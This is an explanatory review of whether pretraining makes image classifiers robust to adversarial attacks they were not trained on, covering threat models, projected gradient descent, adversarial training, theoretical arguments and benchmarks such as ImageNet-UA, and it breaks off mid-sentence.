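# Whether Pretraining Protects Models Against Unseen Attacks, and How to Test It Fairly

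## What does it mean to say that pretraining protects against unseen attacks?

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general dataset before training it for its final task. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers have claimed, in several forms, that a network pretrained on broad, often unlabeled data learns features that are hard to exploit, even with attack methods that its developers never used in training.

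The claim matters because developers cannot list in advance every alteration a deployed model will face. They usually train against a chosen set of alterations, which, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) points out, leaves the model vulnerable to alterations outside that set. Pretraining also creates a risk, since many applications may share one pretrained network. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes attacks on the shared network that work regardless of the task users later train it for.

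### Attacks and threat models

An attack is an input that somebody has made or altered to cause a model to give a wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), showed that an image can look the same as an ordinary one to a person but get a completely different label from a deep image classifier. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The attacks discussed here are all of the kind that the US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls evasion. They happen after training, whereas in poisoning the attacker tampers with the training data.

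A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, which for most image studies is any wrong label. They argue that without a threat model, a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The claim that pretraining "protects against unseen attacks" has this problem. Without limits, it covers an attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and no classifier should keep answering "cat" after that. A testable version has to name the changes it covers, even though the developers did not train on them.

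A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and weights. A black-box attacker can do little or nothing more than submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks can still be practical, because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

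To limit the changes, researchers usually set an attack radius, written ε, and require the change to be no larger than that in some norm. Write the image as a list of numbers and the change as a list δ of the same length. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of δ, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
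- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The choice of norm makes a large difference. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every number by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ radius, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. If the attacker instead changes only one number, from 0 to 1, the change has size 1 in all three norms. That is about a hundredth of the first change's ℓ1 size, but nearly 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. A model trained to withstand small changes to every number has therefore had no training on large changes to a few.

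Norm limits are a simplification. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector whose real attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images without using any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm limit does not imply robustness to realistic attackers. They still defend such tests, arguing that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

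### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every change inside the radius, so attackers search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason to expect the search to be easy. Suppose a model only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n numbers and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the size of the image, even though no single number moves by more than ε. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a deep network in one step.

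Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with this update rule for an ℓ∞ limit:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y) ) )

Here xₖ is the altered image after k steps, y is the correct label, and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each number moves by the step size α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest image within ε of the original. For an ℓ2 limit, attackers usually replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient scaled to a fixed length.

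When training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the search starts from the original image and the gradient keeps pushing a value of 100 upwards, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The value can still fall later if the gradient changes direction, which may happen as other parts of the image change. Attackers often start from a random point inside the radius and run the search several times, because different starts can end in different places.

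Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. PGD may miss the worst change within that radius, so the measured figure can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it. The overstatement can be large under gradient masking, where the search fails even though successful attacks exist. Stronger attack suites such as AutoAttack reduce this risk.

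### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked inputs and to attack them afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for example all δ with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each image, then updates the weights by training on the result with its correct label. A popular variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions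 before and after the attack.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that the method takes about ten times as much computation as normal training when it uses ten PGD steps per image. Adversarially trained models also usually lose some accuracy on clean images. For unseen attacks, the important symbol in the formula is S. If a developer could solve the problem perfectly and reach a loss near zero, no change in S would fool the model, but there is no guarantee for changes outside S. Any protection against those changes is a by-product of the training, and the hope is that pretraining increases it.

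### Pretraining and what comes after it

A pretrained classifier has two parts. The encoder g turns an image x into a representation, a vector of numbers that summarises the image. The head h, often a single linear layer, turns the representation into a probability for each class, so the whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)). Pretraining produces the encoder. A developer then adds a new head for their task and trains either a linear head alone, keeping the encoder frozen (linear probing), or the encoder and head together (fine-tuning).

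Linear probing leaves the pretrained encoder unchanged, so a difference in robustness between two encoders is easier to trace to their pretraining. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and may erase whatever resistance it had.

There are four main kinds of pretraining for images:

- Supervised pretraining teaches the network to predict human labels, typically the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet collection.
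- Self-supervised pretraining makes its training signal from the unlabelled data, for instance by hiding patches of an image and having the network fill them in.
- Image-text pretraining teaches the network to match pictures with their captions, as in the CLIP family of models.
- Adversarial pretraining attacks the training inputs afresh at each step, with or without labels.

Pretraining of any kind on ordinary, unattacked inputs is clean pretraining.

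Adversarial pretraining without labels needs some explanation, since the PGD rule above uses the correct label y. The usual answer builds on contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that takes two random alterations of one image (a crop and a recolouring, say), pulls their representations together and pushes those of other images away. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, let the attacker maximise this contrastive loss. The attack then tries to make the network mistake one image for another image, where an ordinary attack tries to make it mistake one class for another. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, write the result as the same min-max problem with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss:

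min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_con(t(x) + δ, positives, negatives; θ) ]

Here t(x) is a randomly altered copy of the image, the positives are other altered copies of the same image, and the negatives are altered copies of different images. Qi and Shah also warn that some papers use "adversarial pretraining" for a different kind of method, which disturbs the representations instead of the images and is meant to improve ordinary accuracy.

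### Three claims under one name

A developer can use an attack in either of the two training stages, so "pretraining protects against unseen attacks" can mean at least three things.

| Claim | Attack used in pretraining | Attack used in training for the task | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clean pretraining alone makes a model resist attacks | None | None | Any |
| B. Adversarial pretraining against one attack protects against others | One, e.g. ℓ∞ | None, or the same one | A different one, e.g. ℓ2 |
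| C. Pretraining makes later adversarial training carry over better to new attacks | Usually none | One, e.g. ℓ∞ | A different one, e.g. ℓ2 |

Claim A is the boldest and the oldest. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected a version of it in 2014, for the small networks and pretraining methods of that time. A fair test compares the pretrained model with one that has the same design, was trained on the same images, and has also never been exposed to attacks. The two should differ only in how they were pretrained, or in whether they were pretrained at all. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) comes fairly close to this. It mainly compares seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. All eight share an architecture with 23.5 million encoder weights and were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, but only the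 supervised encoder used the labels.

Much confusion about claim A comes from choosing a different comparison. Every attack is unseen by a cleanly pretrained encoder, whereas an adversarially trained model may have trained on the attack used in the test. If the adversarially trained model does better, the result confirms that training on an attack helps against that attack, which nobody disputes. Kim and colleagues label the columns of their main results "seen" for ℓ∞ attacks and "unseen" for ℓ2 and ℓ1. These labels fit the adversarially trained models in the table, but all the columns are unseen for the cleanly trained ones. A comparison of clean pretraining and adversarial training on unseen attacks has to use an attack that neither model trained on.

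The meaning of claim A also depends on how much resistance pretraining is supposed to provide. It could mean that a pretrained model loses somewhat less accuracy than a supervised model under the same attack, or that it remains usable under a strong white-box attack. Evidence for the first, weaker version does not support the second.

Under Claim B, the encoder must be trained on some attack, and the question is how far the benefit extends to others. Testing this takes two comparisons. The first is with an encoder pretrained without attacks, using the same method and data, which shows what the attacks in pretraining added. The second is with ordinary supervised adversarial training against the same attack at the same radius. That training may also protect against attacks in other norms, so without this comparison nobody can tell whether pretraining contributed anything special. Kim and colleagues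 include both comparisons. They also propose a variant in which the encoder stays frozen while the head trains on attacked images. In that model, an attack is unseen only if neither pretraining nor the head's training used it.

Under claim C, pretraining gives adversarial training on the final task a better starting point, even if it confers no resistance by itself. The natural comparison is with a model that starts from random weights and gets the same adversarial training, with the same attack and enough time to converge. If the pretrained model also had extra data, a gain could come from the data alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) avoids this by starting adversarial training from a model trained on clean versions of the same ImageNet images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes 40 pretrained encoders against ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks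 and on ordinary damage such as blur and noise. All of its models are pretrained, so its results can rank kinds of pretraining but can't show that pretraining is better than no pretraining.

"Carry over better" is ambiguous. Suppose pretraining raises robust accuracy by three points on the attack used in training and by three points on a new one. The model is safer against the new attack, but the gap between the two accuracies is as wide as before. Someone deploying the model probably cares more about the added safety than the gap. A researcher who believes that pretrained features are inherently more general would need to show that the gap narrows.

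Some well-known results mix the claims. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) used adversarial training in both stages, which combines B with C. They then tested against the same kind of ℓ∞ attack at the same radius, so their results do not concern unseen attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a cleaner design that crossed no pretraining, clean pretraining or adversarial pretraining with clean or adversarial training of either the head alone or the whole network. Different combinations are relevant to different claims.

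### One classifier, followed through all three

A team building a road-sign classifier might have a million unlabelled street photographs and 20,000 labelled pictures of signs. It might want to know how well the classifier will resist ℓ2 attacks, which the team will never use in training.

To test claim A, the team pretrains an encoder on the street photographs without attacking them, freezes it and trains a linear head on the clean sign pictures. The team then runs the ℓ2 attack and compares the classifier's robust accuracy with that of an identical network trained from random weights on the same clean sign pictures. The second network isn't trained on the street photographs, so higher robust accuracy for the pretrained classifier would show the combined effect of pretraining and its extra data. To test whether pretraining without labels makes a difference, the team would have to label the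 street photographs and pretrain a second encoder on them with supervision.

For claim B, it repeats the pretraining with ℓ∞ attacks on the photographs, and again trains the head on clean pictures. It then uses the same ℓ2 test to compare this classifier with the one from claim A and with a network that had ordinary adversarial training on the labelled signs against the same ℓ∞ attack.

For claim C, the team goes back to the clean encoder, attaches a new head and fine-tunes the whole network on sign pictures under ℓ∞ attack. They compare it with an identical network given the same adversarial training from random weights.

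The answers can differ because a clean encoder can give no protection on its own and still be a good starting point for adversarial training. The classifier from claim A might get every attacked sign wrong while the one from claim C comfortably outperforms the classifier it is compared with.

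## Why might pretraining help against attacks it never saw, and why might it not?

The simplest reason to expect pretraining to help is that learning to resist attacks takes more examples than learning to classify clean images, and pretraining usually draws on far more data than any single task can offer. Other arguments concern the features a network learns without labels, and how a stable encoder makes the classifier built on it more stable. None of these arguments is enough to show that pretraining protects against unseen attacks.

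### The data argument

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) works out how many extra training examples robustness requires in a simple model. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The list equals yθ plus random noise of size σ in every entry, where θ is a fixed vector of length √d. If σ is at most a small constant times the fourth root of d, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. To keep the error at 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the same method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. No other method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the error under attack stays close to 50% whatever the method.

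Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 and σ is 5. The learner multiplies its one training example by the label and uses the result as its weights. A new example then scores about 10,000 in favour of the right answer, give or take 2,600, so errors on clean examples are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4 where the true value is 1. An attacker with a radius of 0.25 can therefore shift the score by 0.25 × 4 × 10,000, or roughly 10,000, which flips about half of the test examples. Averaging 25 training examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the attacker's shift drops to about 2,900, which is far too little to overturn a score of about 10,000.

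Something similar happens with real images. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. Extra data is not always needed for robustness, however. In a second data model with black-or-white inputs, a simple thresholding step removed the need for it.

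Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the first model the additional examples don't need labels. The intuition is that a robust classifier must give the same answer for an image and its close neighbours, and checking this takes no label. Their method, self-training, fits an ordinary classifier to the few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then trains again. Many guesses are wrong, but enough are right that averaging over many examples reduces the noise and preserves the signal. The method needs more unlabelled examples when some are irrelevant to the task. If half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

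Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and ran adversarial training on the combined set. Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% at a radius of 4/255. Using the true labels for those extra images added only 0.4 points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently studied the same question by hiding most of the labels in these two datasets. It also improved on earlier CIFAR-10 results by using extra unlabelled images.

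Carmon and colleagues also used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, without attacks, and this comparison matters more for pretraining than the gains above. The model reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped robustness only when combined with adversarial training. This result fits claim C but doesn't support claim A. The evidence for claim C is still indirect, because self-training uses the unlabelled images during the final adversarial training, whereas pretraining uses them only beforehand.

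These tests also used the same ℓ∞ limit as the training. Carmon and colleagues did get one result that covers attacks of any design. Their classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image. It was trained with random noise but no attacks, and a mathematical guarantee covers every change within a given ℓ2 radius, but not larger changes. At a radius that also covers all ℓ∞ changes up to 2/255, the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

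### Fragile features

A second argument starts from why attacks work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature φ as a function that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·φ(x) is clearly above zero, and robust when that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature is fragile if it is useful but not robust.

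To show that such features exist, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave a randomly chosen answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. A picture that a person would still easily recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures got 63.3% of normal test images right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled all images of a given class as the same wrong class, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers on normal images. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

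A classifier trained on labels uses any features that predict them, including fragile ones. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use labels, so it may ignore the fragile features. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only the fragile features of a supervised classifier, and another containing only the robust features of an adversarially trained one. They trained four networks on each version: a supervised one, a contrastive one, one that fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They then put a linear head on each encoder and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

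With robust features, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79. With fragile features, the lowest was 0.31 and the contrastive network's was 0.43, although the supervised network did well. Attacks built on one kind of network transferred poorly to the others.

The evidence so far favours pretraining, but Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, extracting fragile features from the self-supervised networks. A new contrastive network trained on the contrastive network's fragile features reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised network trained on them reached 18.7% and the other two stayed under 14%. Self-supervised networks apparently have fragile features of their own. An attack built against a supervised classifier may fail on them, but a white-box attacker can build one directly against the self-supervised network.

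Removing non-robust features from the training data did not solve the problem either. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the remaining robust features gives a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues repeated this and tested it with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The supervised classifier kept 3.5% accuracy, or about 12% when the robust features came from a model trained against ℓ2 attacks. The worst of the four methods kept 0.2%. So even if pretraining selects better features, a network might still compute them in a way that an attacker can exploit.

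### From the encoder to the classifier

The most precise argument for pretraining applies to a linear head on a frozen encoder. Write the head's outputs as z = Wg(x), where g is the encoder and W is the head's matrix of weights, and write the loss as L(z, y). The loss is C-Lipschitz if changing z by some distance never changes the loss by more than C times that distance. For an attack δ this gives:

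L(Wg(x+δ), y) − L(Wg(x), y) ≤ C · ‖Wg(x+δ) − Wg(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖W‖ · ‖g(x+δ) − g(x)‖

The first step uses the Lipschitz property, and the second uses ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The last factor, the encoder's movement, is how far the attack shifts the representation. It involves neither the label nor the task, so if pretraining could keep it small for a wide range of changes, every linear head with moderate weights would benefit.

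In a simple two-class example, the head copies a two-number representation straight to its outputs, so ‖W‖ = 1. With Euclidean distance, C is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A clean image from the first class has the representation (2, 0), which gives a loss of 0.13. An attack that shifts the representation to (1.8, 0.2) moves it by 0.28. Under the bound, the loss can rise by at most √2 × 1 × 0.28 = 0.4, and it actually rises by 0.06. An attack that shifts the representation to (0, 2) moves it by 2.83, which raises the bound to 4. The loss actually rises by 2, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

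Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this into a theorem about average loss. For n randomly drawn images, a loss that never exceeds B, and any small ρ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ C · ‖W‖ · (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ of ‖g(xᵢ+δ) − g(xᵢ)‖ + B · √( log(2/ρ) / 2n )

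The two averages on the left are over all images that the task could present, and the final term covers the error from measuring only n of them. A second theorem gives a condition for single images. The answer cannot change if the movement is at most the smallest value, over all wrong classes j, of

(z_y − z_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

Here y is the class the model chose, and W_y and W_j are the rows of W for the two classes. In the example, this is 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the first attack could not have changed the answer.

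Nern and colleagues tested the theory on two encoders adversarially pretrained against ℓ∞ attacks, one on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet. They trained linear heads to classify images from three new datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Intel Image (landscapes and buildings).

| Encoder pretrained on | New task | Average encoder movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
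|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

On ImageNet, the second encoder's average movement was only 1.27. On enlarged clothing pictures it was about 40 times that, and no robustness was left, even though the encoder had been trained on attacks. Its clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the large photographs used in pretraining and the small pictures in the new tasks. An encoder that is stable on one kind of image may therefore be unstable on another. A developer can at least measure the movement on unlabelled images from the new task before training a head.

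The bound is also loose. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of images met the condition in the second theorem, while 42.2% withstood the attack. A large change in the representation doesn't prove that a classifier is vulnerable, because the change may be in directions that the head ignores.

Fine-tuning can lower or raise robustness, so a measurement made beforehand no longer applies afterwards. Nern and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%.

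The bound takes a maximum over a set of allowed changes δ, so it is useful against an unseen attack only if the encoder's output moves little under every change that attack can make. An encoder's output might barely move under any ℓ∞ change of 8/255 and still move a long way when an attacker alters a few pixels heavily. Ordinary contrastive pretraining rewards small movement only under its random crops and recolourings, so it doesn't directly control movement under an attack.

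Small movement in the representations is not a meaningful goal by itself, because a network can achieve it by shrinking them all, as Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) point out in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*. If the encoder's outputs become ten times smaller and the head's weights ten times larger, the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. They instead have the encoder output a probability distribution for each image, and penalise the difference between the distributions for an image and its worst-case neighbour. This difference doesn't depend on the scale of the representation, and they prove that it limits the extra loss under attack on any later task. If two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, though, too strong a penalty pulls both towards the representation of the image halfway between them, and the head may no longer be able to separate them.

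### Contrastive learning may crowd the classes together

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that contrastive learning, the most popular form of self-supervised pretraining, makes models more vulnerable to attack. Contrastive methods usually scale every representation to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Because the loss doesn't use labels, it pushes apart even pictures of two different cats, a pair the paper calls a false negative. The images end up spread almost evenly over the sphere, so each class covers a wide area and many images lie close to a border with another class.

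Supervised contrastive learning, by comparison, uses labels so that it only pushes apart images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised contrastive model, and only 1.19 times for the self-supervised one. Both models had the same architecture, training length and image alterations, and the results are averages over five runs. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, accuracy was 24.3% for the supervised contrastive model, 18.6% for an ordinary supervised model and 13.7% for the self-supervised one.

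Gupta and colleagues then tested the suspected cause by modifying the contrastive loss so that it gradually stopped pushing apart images with similar representations, many of which presumably belonged to the same class. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which makes the explanation more credible than the first comparison alone would.

The theory behind it is less complete because the argument about the sphere leaves out how far an attack can move a representation. Class separation affects how far the representation must move before the answer changes, but robustness depends on both distances. An encoder with crowded classes could still be more robust if its representations moved much less under attack. Çağatan and colleagues report ImageNet results that contradict Gupta and colleagues' findings. The disagreement also concerns fairly weak attacks. At a radius of 8/255,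 Gupta and colleagues' supervised and self-supervised models both scored 0%.

### The pretraining task may not fit the final task

Contrastive pretraining teaches an encoder to ignore changes in colour. That is sensible for recognising dogs, but a road-sign classifier may need to tell a red sign from a blue one. If the encoder's output retains only a faint trace of colour, the head needs large weights to use it, and those weights also amplify any change an attacker causes in the direction that encodes colour. Nern and colleagues also note that an encoder trained for another purpose may not let a linear head separate the new classes well.

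Mismatch is also a problem for adversarial pretraining, where the attacker usually maximises the pretraining loss. Li and colleagues found that input changes chosen to maximise the contrastive loss lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Pretraining against the first kind of attack may therefore give an encoder little training against the second, even if both have the same norm and radius.

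### A theorem against ordinary pretraining

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved that in one setting, no amount of ordinary pretraining is enough to protect a model from attack. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind most language models. Its input includes a few labelled examples of a new task, which it uses to classify a further example without changing its weights. The labelled examples are clean, but an attacker may alter the further example within a limited ℓ2 distance.

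All tasks have two classes and come from one family. Each example is y times a random vector with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and every task rotates these vectors in its own random way. The theorem assumes that:

- all tasks share the same μ and Σ, with μ nonzero and some randomness in every direction;
- the attack radius is smaller than the length of μ;
- the transformer has at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions in which μ has a component;
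- the loss is smooth, convex and always decreasing, with bounded derivatives, and training finds its global minimum within a generous limit on the weights.

Under these conditions, if r is at least 2 and the attack radius is above zero, a transformer pretrained without attacks has a fixed amount of avoidable error under attack, even with infinitely many pretraining tasks and infinitely many examples in the input. With adversarial pretraining, the avoidable error shrinks to zero as the numbers of tasks and examples grow.

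This is because the best classifier for clean inputs weights the features differently from the best one under attack. Before the task's rotation, the clean classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ and the robust one has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the attack radius. Suppose there are two features, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The clean weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature is small but varies very little. This classifier is right on 99% of clean inputs but less than 1% of inputs under an attack of radius 0.54. At that radius τ is 1, and the robust weights are about 0.5 and 0.2. A classifier with these weights is right on 86% of clean inputs and 69% of attacked ones. The second feature is fragile in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but ordinary pretraining would be expected to rely on it because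 it helps so much on clean inputs. When r is 1, the two sets of weights point in the same direction and ordinary pretraining is optimal.

Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, the standard model had 78.0% clean accuracy and 23.8% robust accuracy, while the adversarially pretrained model had 74.6% and 62.4%.

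The theorem rules out only the best possible robustness, so ordinary pretraining could still provide some. It assumes pretraining on labelled tasks, so it doesn't directly cover self-supervised encoders, and it doesn't cover later fine-tuning. Its positive half concerns unseen tasks but not unseen attacks, since the attacker has the same ℓ2 limit in pretraining and in the test. Kumano also found that the need for extra data that Schmidt and colleagues identified returns after pretraining. The model may need only one example of a new task to come close to the best achievable error on clean inputs, but a number proportional to √d to come equally close on attacked ones.

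## What counts as an unseen attack?

Researchers call a test attack "unseen" whether it differs from the training attack in one setting or in almost everything. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier with PGD against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The table lists five ways a later attack could be new, ordered roughly from most to least similar to the training attack.

| What is new | Example |
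|---|---|
| The search algorithm | AutoAttack with the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
| The radius | ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255 |
| The norm | ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 |
| The kind of change | Warping, blur or artificial snow |
| The attack family | For a network-traffic detector, port scans, when training covered only other intrusions |

A new search algorithm hardly makes an attack unseen. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate the set of changes an attacker may make from the procedure that searches it. If only the procedure is new, every change it finds is in the set the developer trained against. A drop in accuracy then means that the earlier test, which used projected gradient descent (PGD), overestimated the model's robustness to that set. The drop doesn't measure protection against changes outside it.

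An attack with a larger radius than the one used in training is unseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 47.5% at that radius and 28.1% at 12/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several ways to make one model robust to varied threats, including a range of radii, and describes the gains so far as limited.

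### A new norm may be only partly new

An ℓ2 change of size r, spread evenly over k values, moves each of them by r/√k. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can take very different forms:

| Values changed | Change to each value | Compared with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.3/255 | Well inside |
| 254 | 8/255 | At the limit |
| 100 | 12.75/255 | 1.6 times the limit |
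| 1 | 127.5/255 | 16 times the limit |

Training against the ℓ∞ limit therefore covers the first change but not the last. How new an ℓ2 test is to the model depends on where the attack puts its changes. A tester can check this by measuring the ℓ∞ size of each successful attack.

Image size matters too. When Dai and colleagues let the attacker also use ℓ2 changes of up to 1, their CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 24.9%. When they repeated the test on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger images, robust accuracy stayed at 49.6%. The ℓ2 attack fooled the model on none of the test images that had withstood the ℓ∞ attack. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, an ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly is only 0.7/255 per color value.

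*A Guide to Robust Generalization* limits the ℓ∞ attacks used in training to 4/255, its unseen ℓ2 attacks to 2, and its unseen ℓ1 attacks to 75. On a picture of that same size, an ℓ1 change of 75 fits within the trained limit even when it is spread evenly over only 4% of the values. Good results on such a test may partly reflect protection the model was trained to have.

### New kinds of change

No norm describes warping, recolouring or artificial weather well. Moving an edge sideways by one pixel looks trivial to a person but can change some pixel values a great deal. Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was only 4.4% accurate when the attacker could also warp the image. When the attacker could recolour the image instead, accuracy stayed at 47.5%, so a new kind of change is not always harder to withstand.

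Random damage to an image differs from an attack because nobody chooses it to fool the model. *Generalist++* (2025) tests its models on standard sets of blurred, brightened and otherwise damaged images, and describes the results as resistance to previously unseen threats. The damage in those sets is random, whereas an attacker who controlled the blur would look for the blur most likely to fool the model on each image.

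*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to test classifiers against attacks of this second sort. A 2023 revision expanded it to 19 attacks. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) of an image x and a list of control numbers δ. In the snow attack, the controls set the brightness of individual snowflakes, and in the warping attack they set how far each pixel moves. PGD searches for the controls that do the most harm within the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which applies to the controls and not to the change in the pixels.

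The main score covers eight attacks: snow, warping, JPEG compression, pixelation, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, shifted colour bars and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. Developers may tune their defences on the other 11 attacks, which include blur and fog, but may not use any of these eight.

A radius of 0.1 means something different for each attack, so the radii need calibration. For CIFAR-10, the first version of the benchmark kept doubling the radius until the robust accuracy of a model trained against that attack fell below 40%. It used six radii per attack, and scored a model M by comparing it with models trained on the attack itself:

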